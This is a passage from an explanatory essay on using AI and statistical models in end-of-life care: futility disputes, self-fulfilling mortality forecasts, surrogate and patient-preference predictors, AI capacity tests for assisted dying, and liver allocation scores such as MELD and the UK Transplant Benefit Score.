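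*Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool (ALERT)* reports interviews with 19 cancer doctors, nurses and social workers about a model that predicts death within six months. The clinicians thought an objective estimate could ease their own distress about planning end-of-life care and give patients time to put their affairs in order or prepare religious and cultural rituals. But they worried that cancer treatment changes too quickly for the model to remain reliable. A model trained on patients who had no access to a new drug will be too pessimistic about patients whose lives the drug extends. The clinicians also feared that patients would suffer if someone delivered the news badly, which a better model would not prevent.

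*Improving End-of-Life Care Through AI-Based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) describes a programme at eight American hospitals that combined AI forecasts with training for clinicians, alerts delivered by a person, and more palliative care staff. The extra staff matter because an alert is of little use to Mr Varga if the palliative care team cannot see him for a month.

### What "futile" could mean

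Mrs Dekker's daughter may want to continue with the ventilator while the doctors consider it futile. Prince and colleagues describe several things the doctors could mean by "futile", and AI would contribute something different to each.

They may mean that the treatment is very unlikely to work, and a forecast is directly relevant to that claim. Researchers have built models that predict whether a shock will restart a stopped heart, and how likely a ventilated patient is to die within 30 days, 90 days or a year. If the medical profession had agreed on a chance of success below which doctors may refuse treatment, a good model could help establish whether Mrs Dekker's chance was that low. Prince and colleagues want any such model to be at least as accurate as current practice and tested on local patients, since most of the data used to train medical AI comes from the United States. Even with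 an accurate model, people would still have to choose the cut-off.

Or the doctors may mean that the treatment would work, but that the life it would preserve is not worth having. Prince and colleagues give the example of surgery for a blocked bowel in a patient who is permanently unconscious. The operation might succeed without the patient being aware of it. Forecasts matter less here than the patient's goals. Software could set out what each side believes about the prognosis and the aims of treatment, and show where they disagree only about facts. Mrs Dekker's daughter might think that her mother will go home as she was before, while a doctor might be overstating how certain it is that she won't. Correcting both errors could end the dispute, or reveal that they disagree about what kind of life would be acceptable. Software might also try to predict what Mrs Dekker herself would have chosen.

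When the real objection is that the treatment costs too much or that someone else needs the bed, a model could estimate costs and benefits, but people with the authority to ration care would still have to decide what is fair. The doctors should tell the daughter that the objection is about cost or the need for the bed.

Some hospitals avoid defining futility and rely on a fair procedure. Prince and colleagues consider whether AI could help with that too, and mention Family Winner, a program for divorcing couples. Each person assigns points to the disputed items to show how much they value them, and the program suggests how to divide them. This seems hard to apply to a ventilator, which is either on or off. The two sides could still bargain over the length of a trial of treatment, or over waiting until a son arrives from abroad, but a grieving daughter may reasonably object to expressing the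 value of her mother's life in points.

They also propose surveying local people about when treatment stops being worthwhile. A model would compare the family's request with the answers to help judge whether the request was reasonable. This has the same weakness as the Amsterdam tool, which shows what most doctors would choose. A family from a small religious community could look unreasonable just because few of their neighbours share their beliefs. A survey can show that a view is unusual, but that is a poor reason to overrule it when the patient's life is at stake.

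For all these uses, Prince and colleagues insist that AI should only assist the discussion and that doctors or courts must keep final responsibility. They also warn that software may complicate a dispute by adding a third opinion. If the doctors put Mrs Dekker's chance of survival at 5% and a model estimates 15%, her daughter has a new reason to keep opposing the withdrawal of life support, and she may be right to oppose it.

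Prince and colleagues think that greater accuracy may sometimes justify using a model that nobody can explain, especially since doctors often can't fully explain their own judgements. That position is reasonable for many forecasts but weaker for futility, because, as they note, disputes over futility often arise when families do not understand why doctors want to stop treatment. Their proposals are largely theoretical, so it is not yet clear whether any of this software would reduce the number of disputes or give families and doctors more to argue about.

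### Forecasts that come true because doctors act on them

The case for using AI in these disputes depends on accurate forecasts, but accuracy is very hard to measure once doctors withdraw treatment. Suppose a model predicts that 100 patients like Mrs Dekker will die, when 20 of them would recover if treatment continued. Doctors withdraw treatment from 90 of the 100, chosen at random, and all 90 die. Of the ten who remain on treatment, two can be expected to recover.

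The hospital then finds that 98 of the 100 patients died, so the forecast looks 98% correct. If all 100 had stayed on treatment, it would have been 80% correct. Eighteen of the patients who died could have recovered, but the hospital's figures don't distinguish them from the 72 whose treatment also stopped and who would have died anyway.

Checking the model's calibration will not reveal the mistake. If the developer retrains the model on these records, it will predict a 98% risk of death for such patients, which matches the death rate in the records. Doctors who used to continue treating ten in every 100 of these patients may now continue treating none. All 100 will then die, which will seem to confirm the forecast.

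Doctors can fall into this trap without software if they give up on a kind of patient they wrongly believe is hopeless. Prince and colleagues worry that AI could worsen the problem, because a model may learn from outcomes that its own forecasts helped to cause. The more hospitals use it, the fewer patients will receive the treatment that could prove it wrong. But alerts that save patients, like the heart-tracing ones, make a model look less accurate, as explained earlier. A hospital that judged models only by their apparent accuracy could therefore prefer one that leads doctors to give up on patients.

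Alerts that prompt conversations could produce a milder version of the problem. A patient who hears that she will probably die within six months may decline a treatment that would have kept her alive longer. That may be the right choice for her, but her early death would then count as evidence that the model was accurate. The results from Tennessee show no sign of shorter survival, although patients there were responding to an offer of palliative care, not to a forecast of death.

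Prince and colleagues suggest giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions have influenced. In the example, the developer would ignore the 90 patients whose treatment stopped and look only at the other ten. Two of them recovered, which correctly puts the forecast's accuracy at about 80%. But ten patients is a very small sample. If the hospital repeated the exercise many times, there would be no survivors among the ten in about one attempt in ten.

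The correction also works only because the doctors in the example chose at random. Real doctors tend to continue treating the patients who look strongest, or whose families insist. Suppose six of the ten recovered because of this selection. A model trained only on those ten would predict a 60% chance of survival for all 100 patients, three times the true figure, and might lead families to prolong a great deal of hopeless treatment.

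A statistician can try to allow for this by comparing patients whose treatment stopped with similar patients whose treatment continued. This works only if the records contain whatever influenced the doctors. They will probably include Mrs Dekker's blood pressure, but perhaps not that she looked worse to an experienced nurse, or that her daughter cried and asked for more time. And if doctors always withdraw treatment from a certain kind of patient, the statistician has nobody to compare those patients with.

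Large collections of records may include patients whose doctors had no AI forecast, or who received treatment despite a bad one. Prince and colleagues think such cases could help. But doctors without AI still made their own forecasts and withdrew treatment because of them. Prince and colleagues admit that a model free of AI's influence may still be as flawed in this respect as doctors' own predictions. Another drawback of older records is that treatment may have improved since.

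The most reliable test of the model would be to continue treatment for some randomly chosen patients, whatever it predicted. That would be indefensible for patients who have clearly refused further treatment. Researchers could consider it only where both the doctors and the surrogate were unsure, and the results might not apply to patients whom everyone considered hopeless.

A hospital could also agree to wait a set number of days before withdrawing treatment because of a forecast. The one-week trial that Mrs Dekker's doctors are considering would do this for her. A week would give some of the patients who can recover time to show it, but those who need a month to improve would still die, and those who can't recover would have another week of discomfort.

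None of these corrections is complete, but reporting how many of the deaths followed a decision to stop treatment, alongside a mortality model's accuracy, is a simpler precaution that takes almost no extra work. In the example, 90 of the 98 deaths did, which should make any doctor hesitate before telling a family that the model is 98% accurate.

### When the family and the doctors still disagree

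Suppose Mrs Dekker's doctors rely on such a forecast, and her daughter still refuses to let them stop the ventilator. The American Medical Association recommends a five-step process for resolving a dispute like this. If it fails, the doctors refer the case to an ethics committee, then look for another institution willing to take the patient, and only then stop treatment.

In Texas, a doctor who has consulted an ethics committee may withdraw treatment that he judges futile. The daughter can argue against withdrawal, but if she loses, the ventilator can be turned off despite her refusal. Prince and colleagues report criticisms that such committees may simply pass the decision from one group of doctors to another, and that they often have neither clear criteria nor outside review.

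Canadian doctors may not withdraw such treatment on their own authority and must try to resolve the conflict with the substitute decision-maker. If they fail, that person or an independent board makes the final decision, so the doctors have to persuade someone else.

A mortality model would probably carry more weight under the Texan procedure than under the Canadian one. A committee made up mostly of doctors may find a 98% risk of death decisive, and no outsider has to check where the number came from. Under the Canadian procedure, the daughter could hear the same figure and still say no. But the figure could mislead an independent board just as easily, so the board would also need to ask how many of the deaths followed a withdrawal of treatment.

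Requiring doctors or courts to keep final responsibility prevents software from making the final decision, but it doesn't settle which procedure is better, because it leaves open whether a doctor may overrule a family. Taken literally, the requirement also doesn't fit the Canadian arrangement, in which a relative, such as the patient's daughter, may make the final decision.

The two procedures also risk different mistakes. If the forecast is wrong, the Texan procedure is more likely to end the life of someone who could have recovered. The Canadian procedure protects families better against that error, but it relies more on the family knowing what the patient would have wanted. If Mrs Dekker's daughter is mistaken about that, her mother may spend her last weeks on a machine she would have refused.

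## Deciding for patients who cannot speak for themselves

Before asking Mrs Dekker's daughter what her mother would have wanted, the doctors should check whether they can lighten the sedation enough to ask Mrs Dekker herself. If she has the capacity to decide, her present wishes come first, and she may refuse the ventilator even if her daughter objects. *Should Artificial Intelligence Augment Medical Decision Making?* (Lamanna and Byrne, 2018) describes capacity as the ability to understand the relevant information, appreciate its significance, reason about the options and communicate a choice.

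If she can't do all of that, the doctors look for an advance directive, a document she wrote while she still had capacity, recording which treatments she would accept. If she never wrote one, or it doesn't cover her situation, her daughter makes a "substituted judgment". *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this into a factual question, what the patient would have decided in these circumstances, and an ethical claim, that the right choice is to do the same. The daughter is not supposed to consider what she would want for herself. If nobody can work out what Mrs Dekker would have chosen, the decision is based on her best interests, meaning whatever would be best for her overall.

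The legal force of these steps varies by country. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors in Singapore must consider the patient's best interests when deciding about resuscitation, but the law does not require them to follow her written plan or the proxy she appointed.

Most people in intensive care don't have a directive, Prince and colleagues report, and clinicians often can't get a form that a patient completed elsewhere. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the orders in the medical record matched patients' stated wishes only 30.2% of the time. So the decision often depends on how well a relative can guess what the patient would want.

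### How often relatives are right

Because an unconscious patient can't confirm a guess about her wishes, researchers test surrog
ates' guesses with people who can still answer. They describe an imaginary illness to someone, ask which treatments she would want, and separately ask a relative acting as her surrogate to predict her answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates' predictions were correct about 68% of the time. Several studies found that doctors did worse.

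In discussing this evidence, Prince and colleagues say that surrogates get a patient's preferences wrong in a third to a half of cases, but later contradict this by saying that surrogates are no more reliable than chance. The studies support an average error rate of about a third. Surrogates' 68% accuracy is clearly better than chance, since a coin toss would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question.

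The claim about chance has some basis, because relatives can score well just by giving the popular answer. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patient and relative considered whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. Relatives predicted 192 of the 200 answers correctly, but 195 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always answered "yes" would have done slightly better. Patients were much more divided when they had to choose between the drug and a certain kind of clinical trial, and on that question relatives agreed with them no more often than expected by chance.

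Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, may show how the stronger claim arose. They first say that surrogates do only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best. A few pages later they drop this condition and say that surrogates' accuracy in general "seems to hover around chance". Accuracy varies so much between scenarios that any single figure is only a rough guide. In studies of dementia and similar conditions, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports agreement from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%.

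Families can discuss a patient's wishes beforehand, but doing so improves surrogates' predictions less than one might expect. Shalowitz and colleagues found that surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes were no more accurate than others, and neither were surrogates the patient had chosen. A few studies of dementia had different results, including one from 1994 in which earlier discussion was associated with noticeably better predictions. *I Wish I Knew* suggests that these conversations mainly make relatives less likely to say they don't know, without necessarily making their predictions more accurate.

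Surrogates make some of these errors even when they know what the patient would want. Those interviewed for *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* believed they should respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* describes a study in which 78% of surrogates, mostly white, educated American women, gave more weight to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. Mrs Dekker's daughter might know that her mother would refuse and still be unable to say so.

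### How long a wish lasts

People also change their minds. Prince and colleagues cite a review by Auriemma, Nguyen and Bronheim in which about 70% of patients' preferences for end-of-life care stayed the same over time. If that is right, a questionnaire Mrs Dekker filled in some years ago might predict her wishes today about as well as her daughter does. The two figures come from different kinds of study, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that even if we knew exactly what someone used to want, we would still be quite unsure what they want now.

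Suppose software correctly identifies how 80% of patients would have answered a yes-or-no question about their wishes a year ago, and 30% of patients have since changed their answer. If the software's errors are unrelated to the changes, it matches the current wishes of 62% of patients. These are the 56% whose earlier answer it got right and who have not changed it, plus the 6% whose earlier answer it got wrong and who have since switched to the answer it gave.

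A relative who visited last week may have noticed the change, which a ten-year-old directive can't reflect. This is one reason Prince and colleagues want the decision to give some weight to the patient's best interests as well as her predicted preference. They think this matters most when the prediction is that she would refuse life-sustaining treatment. If doctors continue treatment because of a wrong prediction, they can still stop later, though she may suffer in the meantime.

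### Predicting from similar people

Shalowitz and colleagues asked whether a computer that didn't know the patient could predict her wishes as well as her relatives could. They started with a simple rule, drawn from surveys of the American public. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and doesn't want it otherwise. On scenarios from earlier studies, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time. The surrogates probably scored this high because the scenarios were easier than average.

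The rule would keep Mrs Dekker on the ventilator, provided she could still think and talk afterwards, because a 40% chance of leaving hospital is far above 1%. It doesn't account for breathlessness or needing help at home, which she and her daughter might care about.

A patient preference predictor is a model meant to improve on such rules. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts that Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014 to survey large numbers of people about their background, health, values and what they would choose in hypothetical illnesses. A clinician would then enter an incapacitated patient's characteristics and condition, and the model would estimate how likely she was to want a treatment. Shalowitz and colleagues had already suggested three ways to use the estimate. The surrogate could consider it alongside what she knows, the estimate could replace the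 surrogate, or people could state in an advance directive which of the two they preferred to rely on.

Lamanna and Byrne would train the model on social media and on real decisions in health records, instead of on surveys. Real decisions have the advantage that people had to live with the results, but they also reflect other people's influence. In one prostate cancer study that Lamanna and Byrne describe, the best predictor of a man's treatment was his doctor's specialty. Men who saw urologists tended to choose surgery, while those who saw radiation oncologists tended to choose radiotherapy. The predictions of a model trained on those records would reflect referrals rather than the patients' own preferences.

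### Predicting from the patient's own words

Earp and colleagues propose a personalised version. They would fine-tune an existing language model, which means training it further, on text by or about one patient. This text could include her emails, medical records, transcripts of consultations and answers to questions about hypothetical illnesses. If she has already lost capacity, it could also include relatives' answers about her.

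| | Population predictor | Personalised predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Many people's characteristics and treatment choices | The patient's own writing, records and answers, added to a general language model |
| Question | What would people like her choose? | What would she choose, and how would she want others to decide? |
| Output | The probability that she would want a treatment | A predicted choice, how strong and certain the preference is, and possibly reasons |
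| Use at the bedside | The clinician enters her details and discusses the result with the surrogate | The surrogate and clinician question the model and compare its answers with what they know |

The question about how others should decide is a useful addition, because Mrs Dekker might care more about her daughter being at peace with the decision than about the decision itself.

### What researchers have built

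*Patient preference predictors revisited* (October 2025) reports that nobody had adopted a predictor in clinical care in the 18 years since the idea first appeared. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that Earp's group was still working on its full prototype in April 2026.

The most substantial test, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), used survey answers from 1,811 people in Switzerland. Researchers trained three models to predict whether each person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped. The first used only demographic data, the second used information that health records would probably contain, and the third added more about the person's own preferences. The best model was right 70.6% of the time, and all three were more accurate than the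 participants' partners.

*Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation is associated with higher preferences*, another analysis of the same Swiss survey, reports that 65.2% of respondents wanted CPR. If the share was similar among the 1,811, predicting "yes" for everybody would have been right about 65% of the time. The best model would then have added only about five percentage points, although predicting "yes" for everybody may itself have been more accurate than some partners.

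In the same analysis, only 9.3% of respondents correctly judged a 70-year-old's chance of surviving CPR outside hospital, and those who overestimated it were more likely to want CPR. A model could predict such a person's answer perfectly and still lead to a choice she would have changed after a brief conversation with a doctor.

Sim and colleagues tested something closer to the personalised idea. Fifteen people told a system based on GPT-4o about their preferences and then considered five situations in which they might need CPR. They agreed with the system's decisions 86.7% of the time, or in about 65 of 75 cases. This is encouraging, but the participants were awake and had just trained the system themselves, which made the task easier than predicting the wishes of someone who had never used it. NUS Medicine's page on a related project in Singapore, *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*,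 gives the same 86.7% for an early prototype, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence.

Other researchers have tested language models on synthetic patients, whose choices a computer generates from patterns in real patients' answers. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly predicted about 70% of choices between cancer treatments. In the same group's *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, it reached 80% for kidney transplants after seeing five earlier choices by each patient. These results suggest that a model can pick up a consistent pattern from a few examples, but they provide little evidence about whether a real person's pattern would stay the same during a serious illness.

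Testing a predictor in hospital is much harder. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* describes a project at Harborview, a hospital in Seattle, that was still in its "conceptual phase". The project's researcher can confirm a prediction only if the patient survives and later says it was right. Those patients are unlikely to be typical, and surviving may have changed their minds. The researcher hopes the predictor will be right about two-thirds of the time, which is roughly as often as relatives are now.

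### Does an accurate prediction respect the patient?

Some philosophers would still object to using a predictor even if it became clearly more accurate than relatives. If Mrs Dekker were awake and refused the ventilator, her doctors would stop it because she had refused, not because educated women of 70 usually do. In their view, a decision made on her behalf should rest on reasons she would have recognised, rather than on a correlation with her age or education.

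Earp and colleagues reply that it helps to know whether someone would want treatment, even if nobody knows why. That seems right, though only up to a point. Mrs Dekker has not refused treatment, so everyone is guessing what she would want, including a daughter who says "Mum would have hated this." If accuracy didn't matter, it would be hard to explain why we ask the daughter instead of a stranger.

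But a model that is accurate on average can still be wrong about the patients for whom autonomy matters most. If 90% of people in Mrs Dekker's position would refuse further treatment, a model that predicts refusal for all of them is 90% accurate, but it is wrong about everyone who would have wanted to go on. Her daughter may be less accurate overall and still be the only one who knows that Mrs Dekker belongs to the 10%. For someone with unusual values, replacing a relative with a more accurate predictor could lead to much worse decisions.

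The personalised version is meant to solve this, and it could also give reasons. Earp and colleagues imagine a model pointing to an email in which a man wrote, after a friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want to be kept alive like that. The family could read the email and decide how seriously to take it.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that families would do better without such a model. If a patient's files contain a relevant statement, the family should see it, along with its date and recipient, because fine-tuning loses the context that shows whether the patient was joking or upset. If the files contain no such evidence, the model's answer comes from patterns in other people's writing, though it may sound like the patient. She would use AI to search the patient's files and show relevant statements word for word, sorted by whether they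 support or oppose the treatment.

Her proposal is better for most families, because they can check what they are shown. But she goes too far in treating the evidence as either present or absent. A hundred small remarks about hospitals, independence and church might together support a prediction that no single remark would justify, and a model might combine them better than a tired relative. Still, nobody could easily tell a well-supported prediction from a plausible invention, so such predictions deserve less weight than a sentence the patient wrote.

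Much of the dispute would disappear if patients decided in advance. If Mrs Dekker had written that she wanted a predictor consulted, or even followed, using it would carry out her own choice. Without her agreement, the prediction is still evidence of what she would have wanted, and it may be worth having when there is nothing better, especially for people with nobody to speak for them. Six of the 15 participants in Singapore could not name anyone they would trust to do so.

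### When the daughter and the model disagree

Supporters hope that a predictor would also ease the burden on families. Lamanna and Byrne suggest that a surrogate who ends life support might feel a little better if an algorithm had reached the same conclusion. To see how much comfort agreement should give, suppose a daughter judges her parent's wishes correctly 68% of the time, a model does so 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would agree in 57% of cases, and in those cases they would be right 83% of the time. When they disagreed, the model would be right 52% of the time and the daughter 48%.

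So when the model and the surrogate agree, their agreement is good evidence of what the patient would want, though weaker if both tend to misjudge the same unusual patients. When they disagree, the family learns almost nothing about which is right, and the disagreement may still do harm. A daughter who overrules the model could spend years wondering whether she kept her mother alive against her mother's wishes, and one who gives in may feel that she abandoned her mother. Critics cited by Earp and colleagues argue that a predictor used to question surrogates or settle family quarrels should be demonstrably more accurate than the surrogates. None of the published results comes close to justifying that use.

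In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported predictors, but a common view was that surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made, and that this should take priority over the patient's preferences. The other five would not use a predictor because they based decisions on the patient's best interests. Some surrogates worried that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the models would be biased against minorities. To reassure them, a hospital could start by keeping costs out of the model and letting families see what went into it.

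The personalised version also raises privacy concerns. Mrs Dekker's emails may contain her friends' secrets, as well as her own complaints about her daughter, who would be asked to authorise the search. Earp and colleagues would prefer patients to give permission while they still can and to exclude anything they like, such as old social media posts. Hospitals could also run the model on their own computers so that no data left the building. This would keep Mrs Dekker's emails from the software company but not from her family, and she may have been more worried about her family seeing them.

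### AI and the capacity to choose assisted dying

In assisted dying, the patient can say what she wants, but somebody has to judge whether she has the capacity to choose it. Philip Nitschke, the founder of the right-to-die group Exit International, designed the Sarco, a capsule in which a person can end their own life. He proposes that an AI test should assess capacity in place of a psychiatrist, and that only someone who passes should be able to operate the capsule. A psychiatrist, not software, assessed the woman who died in the Sarco's first use, in Switzerland in September 2024.

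Clinicians have some reason to want help with these assessments. Lamanna and Byrne cite a study in which health professionals failed to recognise incapacity 42% of the time. Software could standardise the questions and remove the influence of an assessor's personal objection to assisted dying.

A capacity test cannot be checked against an independent result, as a cancer test can be checked against a biopsy. Developers would have to compare it with the psychiatrists' judgements it is supposed to improve on. A severely depressed person may understand every fact and argue fluently but be unable to believe that she could ever feel better, and she would pass a test that mostly measured understanding and reasoning.

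Wrongly passing an applicant who lacks capacity is also much worse than wrongly failing one who has it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants lack capacity and the test correctly stops 90% of them. The other five could die because of a choice they were not able to make. If applicants can retake the test, and each attempt carries an independent 10% chance of wrongly passing, someone who lacks capacity has a 27% chance of passing within three attempts. An applicant who wrongly fails also suffers, perhaps badly, but can ask for another assessment.

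A psychiatrist who has doubts can treat a patient's depression, speak to her again in a fortnight and find out whether a relative is putting pressure on her. Software might help by alerting the psychiatrist to an answer that needs a second look. Used this way, it could delay a death while a person investigated but could not authorise one.

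## Allocation rules for organs and ventilators

Mrs Dekker may lose her ventilator to a patient who needs it more, even if everyone knows she wants to stay on it. People who need a transplant always face this kind of competition. *New machines that keep donor livers alive outside the body*, from NICE, which assesses treatments for England's National Health Service (NHS), reports that 874 people across the UK received a liver from a deceased donor in 2024/25. About 600 were still waiting in England alone. A liver that one patient doesn't get goes to someone else, whereas an insurer that refuses to pay for a treatment may simply save money.

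Doctors rarely choose freely among everyone who is waiting. In the United States, a computer produces a "match run" for each donated organ. *National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Updates Related to Transplant Oncology*, from OPTN, the network that sets American transplant policy, defines a match run as a ranking of candidates by medical compatibility and criteria set by policy. People therefore control allocation mostly by choosing the criteria, accepting or declining offers, granting exceptions and hearing appeals.

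### How MELD ranks patients by urgency

According to *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, American liver allocation used to depend on how long patients had waited and whether they were in intensive care, on an ordinary ward or at home, so a doctor could improve a patient's chances by admitting him to hospital. A points system adopted in 1996 took account of the patient's confusion and fluid in the abdomen, which two doctors may grade differently.

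In 2002 the United States began to use the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD), which relies only on laboratory results. Its developers had designed it to predict deaths after a procedure that diverts blood past a scarred liver, and *Validation of MELD 3.0 and ReMELD-Na scoring systems* recounts how it later proved useful for patients awaiting transplants. The original formula is:

MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

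Bilirubin is a yellow pigment that a healthy liver removes from the blood, and creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove. Laboratories measure both in milligrams per decilitre. INR, the international normalised ratio, compares the time a patient's blood takes to clot with the normal time, so it has no unit. It rises when the liver makes too few clotting proteins. *Comparison of Postoperative MELD‐Based Scores in Predicting Mortality After Liver Transplantation* gives the same formula, in which any test result below 1 counts as 1 and creatinine above 4 counts as 4.

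Mr Lowe, an invented patient with severe scarring of the liver, has a bilirubin of 4, an INR of 2 and a creatinine of 2. His score is 5.24 + 7.76 + 6.63 + 6.43, or about 26. Because the formula uses natural logarithms, doubling a given result always adds the same number of points, whatever its starting value. Doubling the INR adds 7.8 points and doubling creatinine adds 6.6. Doubling bilirubin, which causes the yellow skin his family notices most, adds only 2.6, so it has the least effect on his place in the queue.

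The United States added blood sodium to the score in 2016 and moved to the current version, MELD 3.0, in 2023. The earlier versions were unfair to women. Creatinine comes from muscle, and women have less muscle on average, so their results made their kidneys look healthier than they were. *New Developments and Challenges in Liver Transplantation* notes that women were less likely to receive a transplant than men with identical scores, partly because large donor livers often do not fit them.

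MELD 3.0 gives women an extra 1.33 points, adds albumin (a protein that the liver makes), changes the other weights and caps creatinine at 3. If Mr Lowe's sodium and albumin are normal, his score is still 26, but a woman with the same results now scores 28. *From MASLD to MELD 3.0* reports that the new version would have moved 8.8% of the patients who died while waiting into a higher category, and most of them were women. The revision made the score fairer to women but hardly changed its overall accuracy. In pairs of patients, the one who died sooner had the higher score 86.9% of the time with MELD 3.0 and 86.2% of the time with the previous version.

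A MELD score estimates a patient's risk of dying within about three months without a transplant. Using it to rank patients also requires the value judgement that the sickest should go first. *Liver transplantation in elderly patients* warns that such a rule can lead to futile transplants unless it excludes patients who are too ill to live long after the operation.

The score also understates some patients' need for a transplant. A woman with a small liver cancer may have nearly normal blood results, and so a low score, while her tumour grows until a transplant can no longer cure her. Her doctors can ask the National Liver Review Board for an exception that gives her a higher score. The board consists of transplant doctors from across the country, and if it refuses, the hospital can appeal, as OPTN's *Further Enhancements to the National Liver Review Board* explains.

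UPMC's *Denied Candidates for MELD Score Exception Requests for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) reports that patients whose requests the review board denied had more and larger tumours than those whose requests it approved. The system puts the sickest patients first, but the reviewers probably also considered how much a transplant would help, since aggressive cancers more often return afterwards.

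### Urgency or benefit

Britain faced the same choice when it replaced regional liver allocation with a national scheme in 2018. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three goals the NHS considered: need, utility and benefit. These are the first three rows below, and the other rows are further principles people use to share scarce treatment.

| Principle | Who goes first | Main objection |
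|---|---|---|
| Need | The patient most likely to die soon without treatment | Some of the sickest die soon even with it |
| Utility | The patient who will live longest after treatment | The sickest may never get it |
| Benefit | The patient whose life it will lengthen most | It requires two forecasts, and both may be wrong |
| Waiting time | The patient who has waited longest | Some patients cannot survive a long wait |
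| Priority to the young | The patient who has had least life so far | Older patients also want to live |
| Lottery | Whoever wins a random draw | It ignores differences in need and benefit |

Britain chose to allocate livers from deceased donors by the expected benefit of a transplant. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues used the national transplant registry to build one model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. They then simulated allocation for patients whose records they had not used to build the models. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that in simulation, ranking patients by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life.

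*Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* reports that the Transplant Benefit Score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. A computer estimates how much of the next five years each patient would live with the donor's liver, and how much without a transplant. The score is the difference between the two estimates, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. Because the score depends partly on the donor, the ranking changes with every liver.

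The five-year limit matters a great deal. The figures below are invented.

| | Woman aged 28 | Man aged 63 |
|---|---|---|
| Years alive in the next five, without a transplant | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Years alive in the next five, with one | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| **Benefit over five years** | **1.1** | **2.4** |
| Total years left, without a transplant | 6 | 2.5 |
| Total years left, with one | 35 | 14 |
| **Benefit over a lifetime** | **29** | **11.5** |

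The man comes first if we count only the next five years, but the woman comes first if we count the rest of their lives, and neither calculation contains a mistake.

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the limit also makes scores depend mostly on how long patients would survive without a transplant. About 85% of patients survive for five years after a transplant, so almost everyone's forecast with a new liver is close to 4.5 years. The NHS adopted the scheme to take account of benefit, but in practice it ranks people largely by need.

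### The dispute over younger patients

Younger patients waited 156 days longer on average for a liver transplant than patients over 60, according to NHS figures reported by the BBC and cited in TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits*. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, however ill they were.

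A longer wait can be fair. The woman in the example can survive longer without a transplant, so if the man gets this liver and she gets the next, both may live. A lifetime count would put her first even if she could safely wait another year and he could not. After the scheme began, more livers went to older patients, death rates on the waiting list became similar across age groups, and fewer people died soon after joining the list. Someone who thinks every patient should face the same risk of dying while waiting could call this a success.

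That defence works only if younger patients get a liver before it is too late. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, quotes a 2024 modelling study by Attia, Webb and colleagues that casts doubt on whether they do. The study found that the score predicted more benefit for some older patients who were too well to qualify for the waiting list than for many younger patients with very severe disease.

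The patient groups also object that the score leaves out what waiting is like. One transplant patient described two years of being too ill to do anything but nap on the sofa, and another had secretly planned to end her life. The groups want the scheme to take quality of life into account. That would be reasonable, but whoever revised the formula would have to decide how many months of such misery should outweigh a given risk of death.

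NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* gives the official results up to September 2025. In the years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly. These figures do not suggest that the scheme has made patients as a whole worse off, but they do not show how much of any improvement came from the score. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that sharing livers nationally may have helped by sending more of them to regions that used to have too few.

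In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) criticised the model for a separate fault: it predicted that a patient with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. Narayanan and colleagues explain that the developers had fitted separate formulas to the two groups, and that the cancer patients in the data may have been healthier in other ways. For about three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. Each formula looked sensible on its own, but any doctor shown the two patients side by side would have rejected the prediction.

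NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, updated the formulas in October 2022. In May 2023 it also stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital, even though the statisticians had found that this helped predict survival. It then reviewed the whole scheme, and its *Medical Director Bulletin* (2025) announced that the review was complete and that work to implement the changes had begun. In *NLOS*, its response to the recommendations, the charity PSC Support strongly agreed that the scheme had to change.

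### What doctors decide after the ranking

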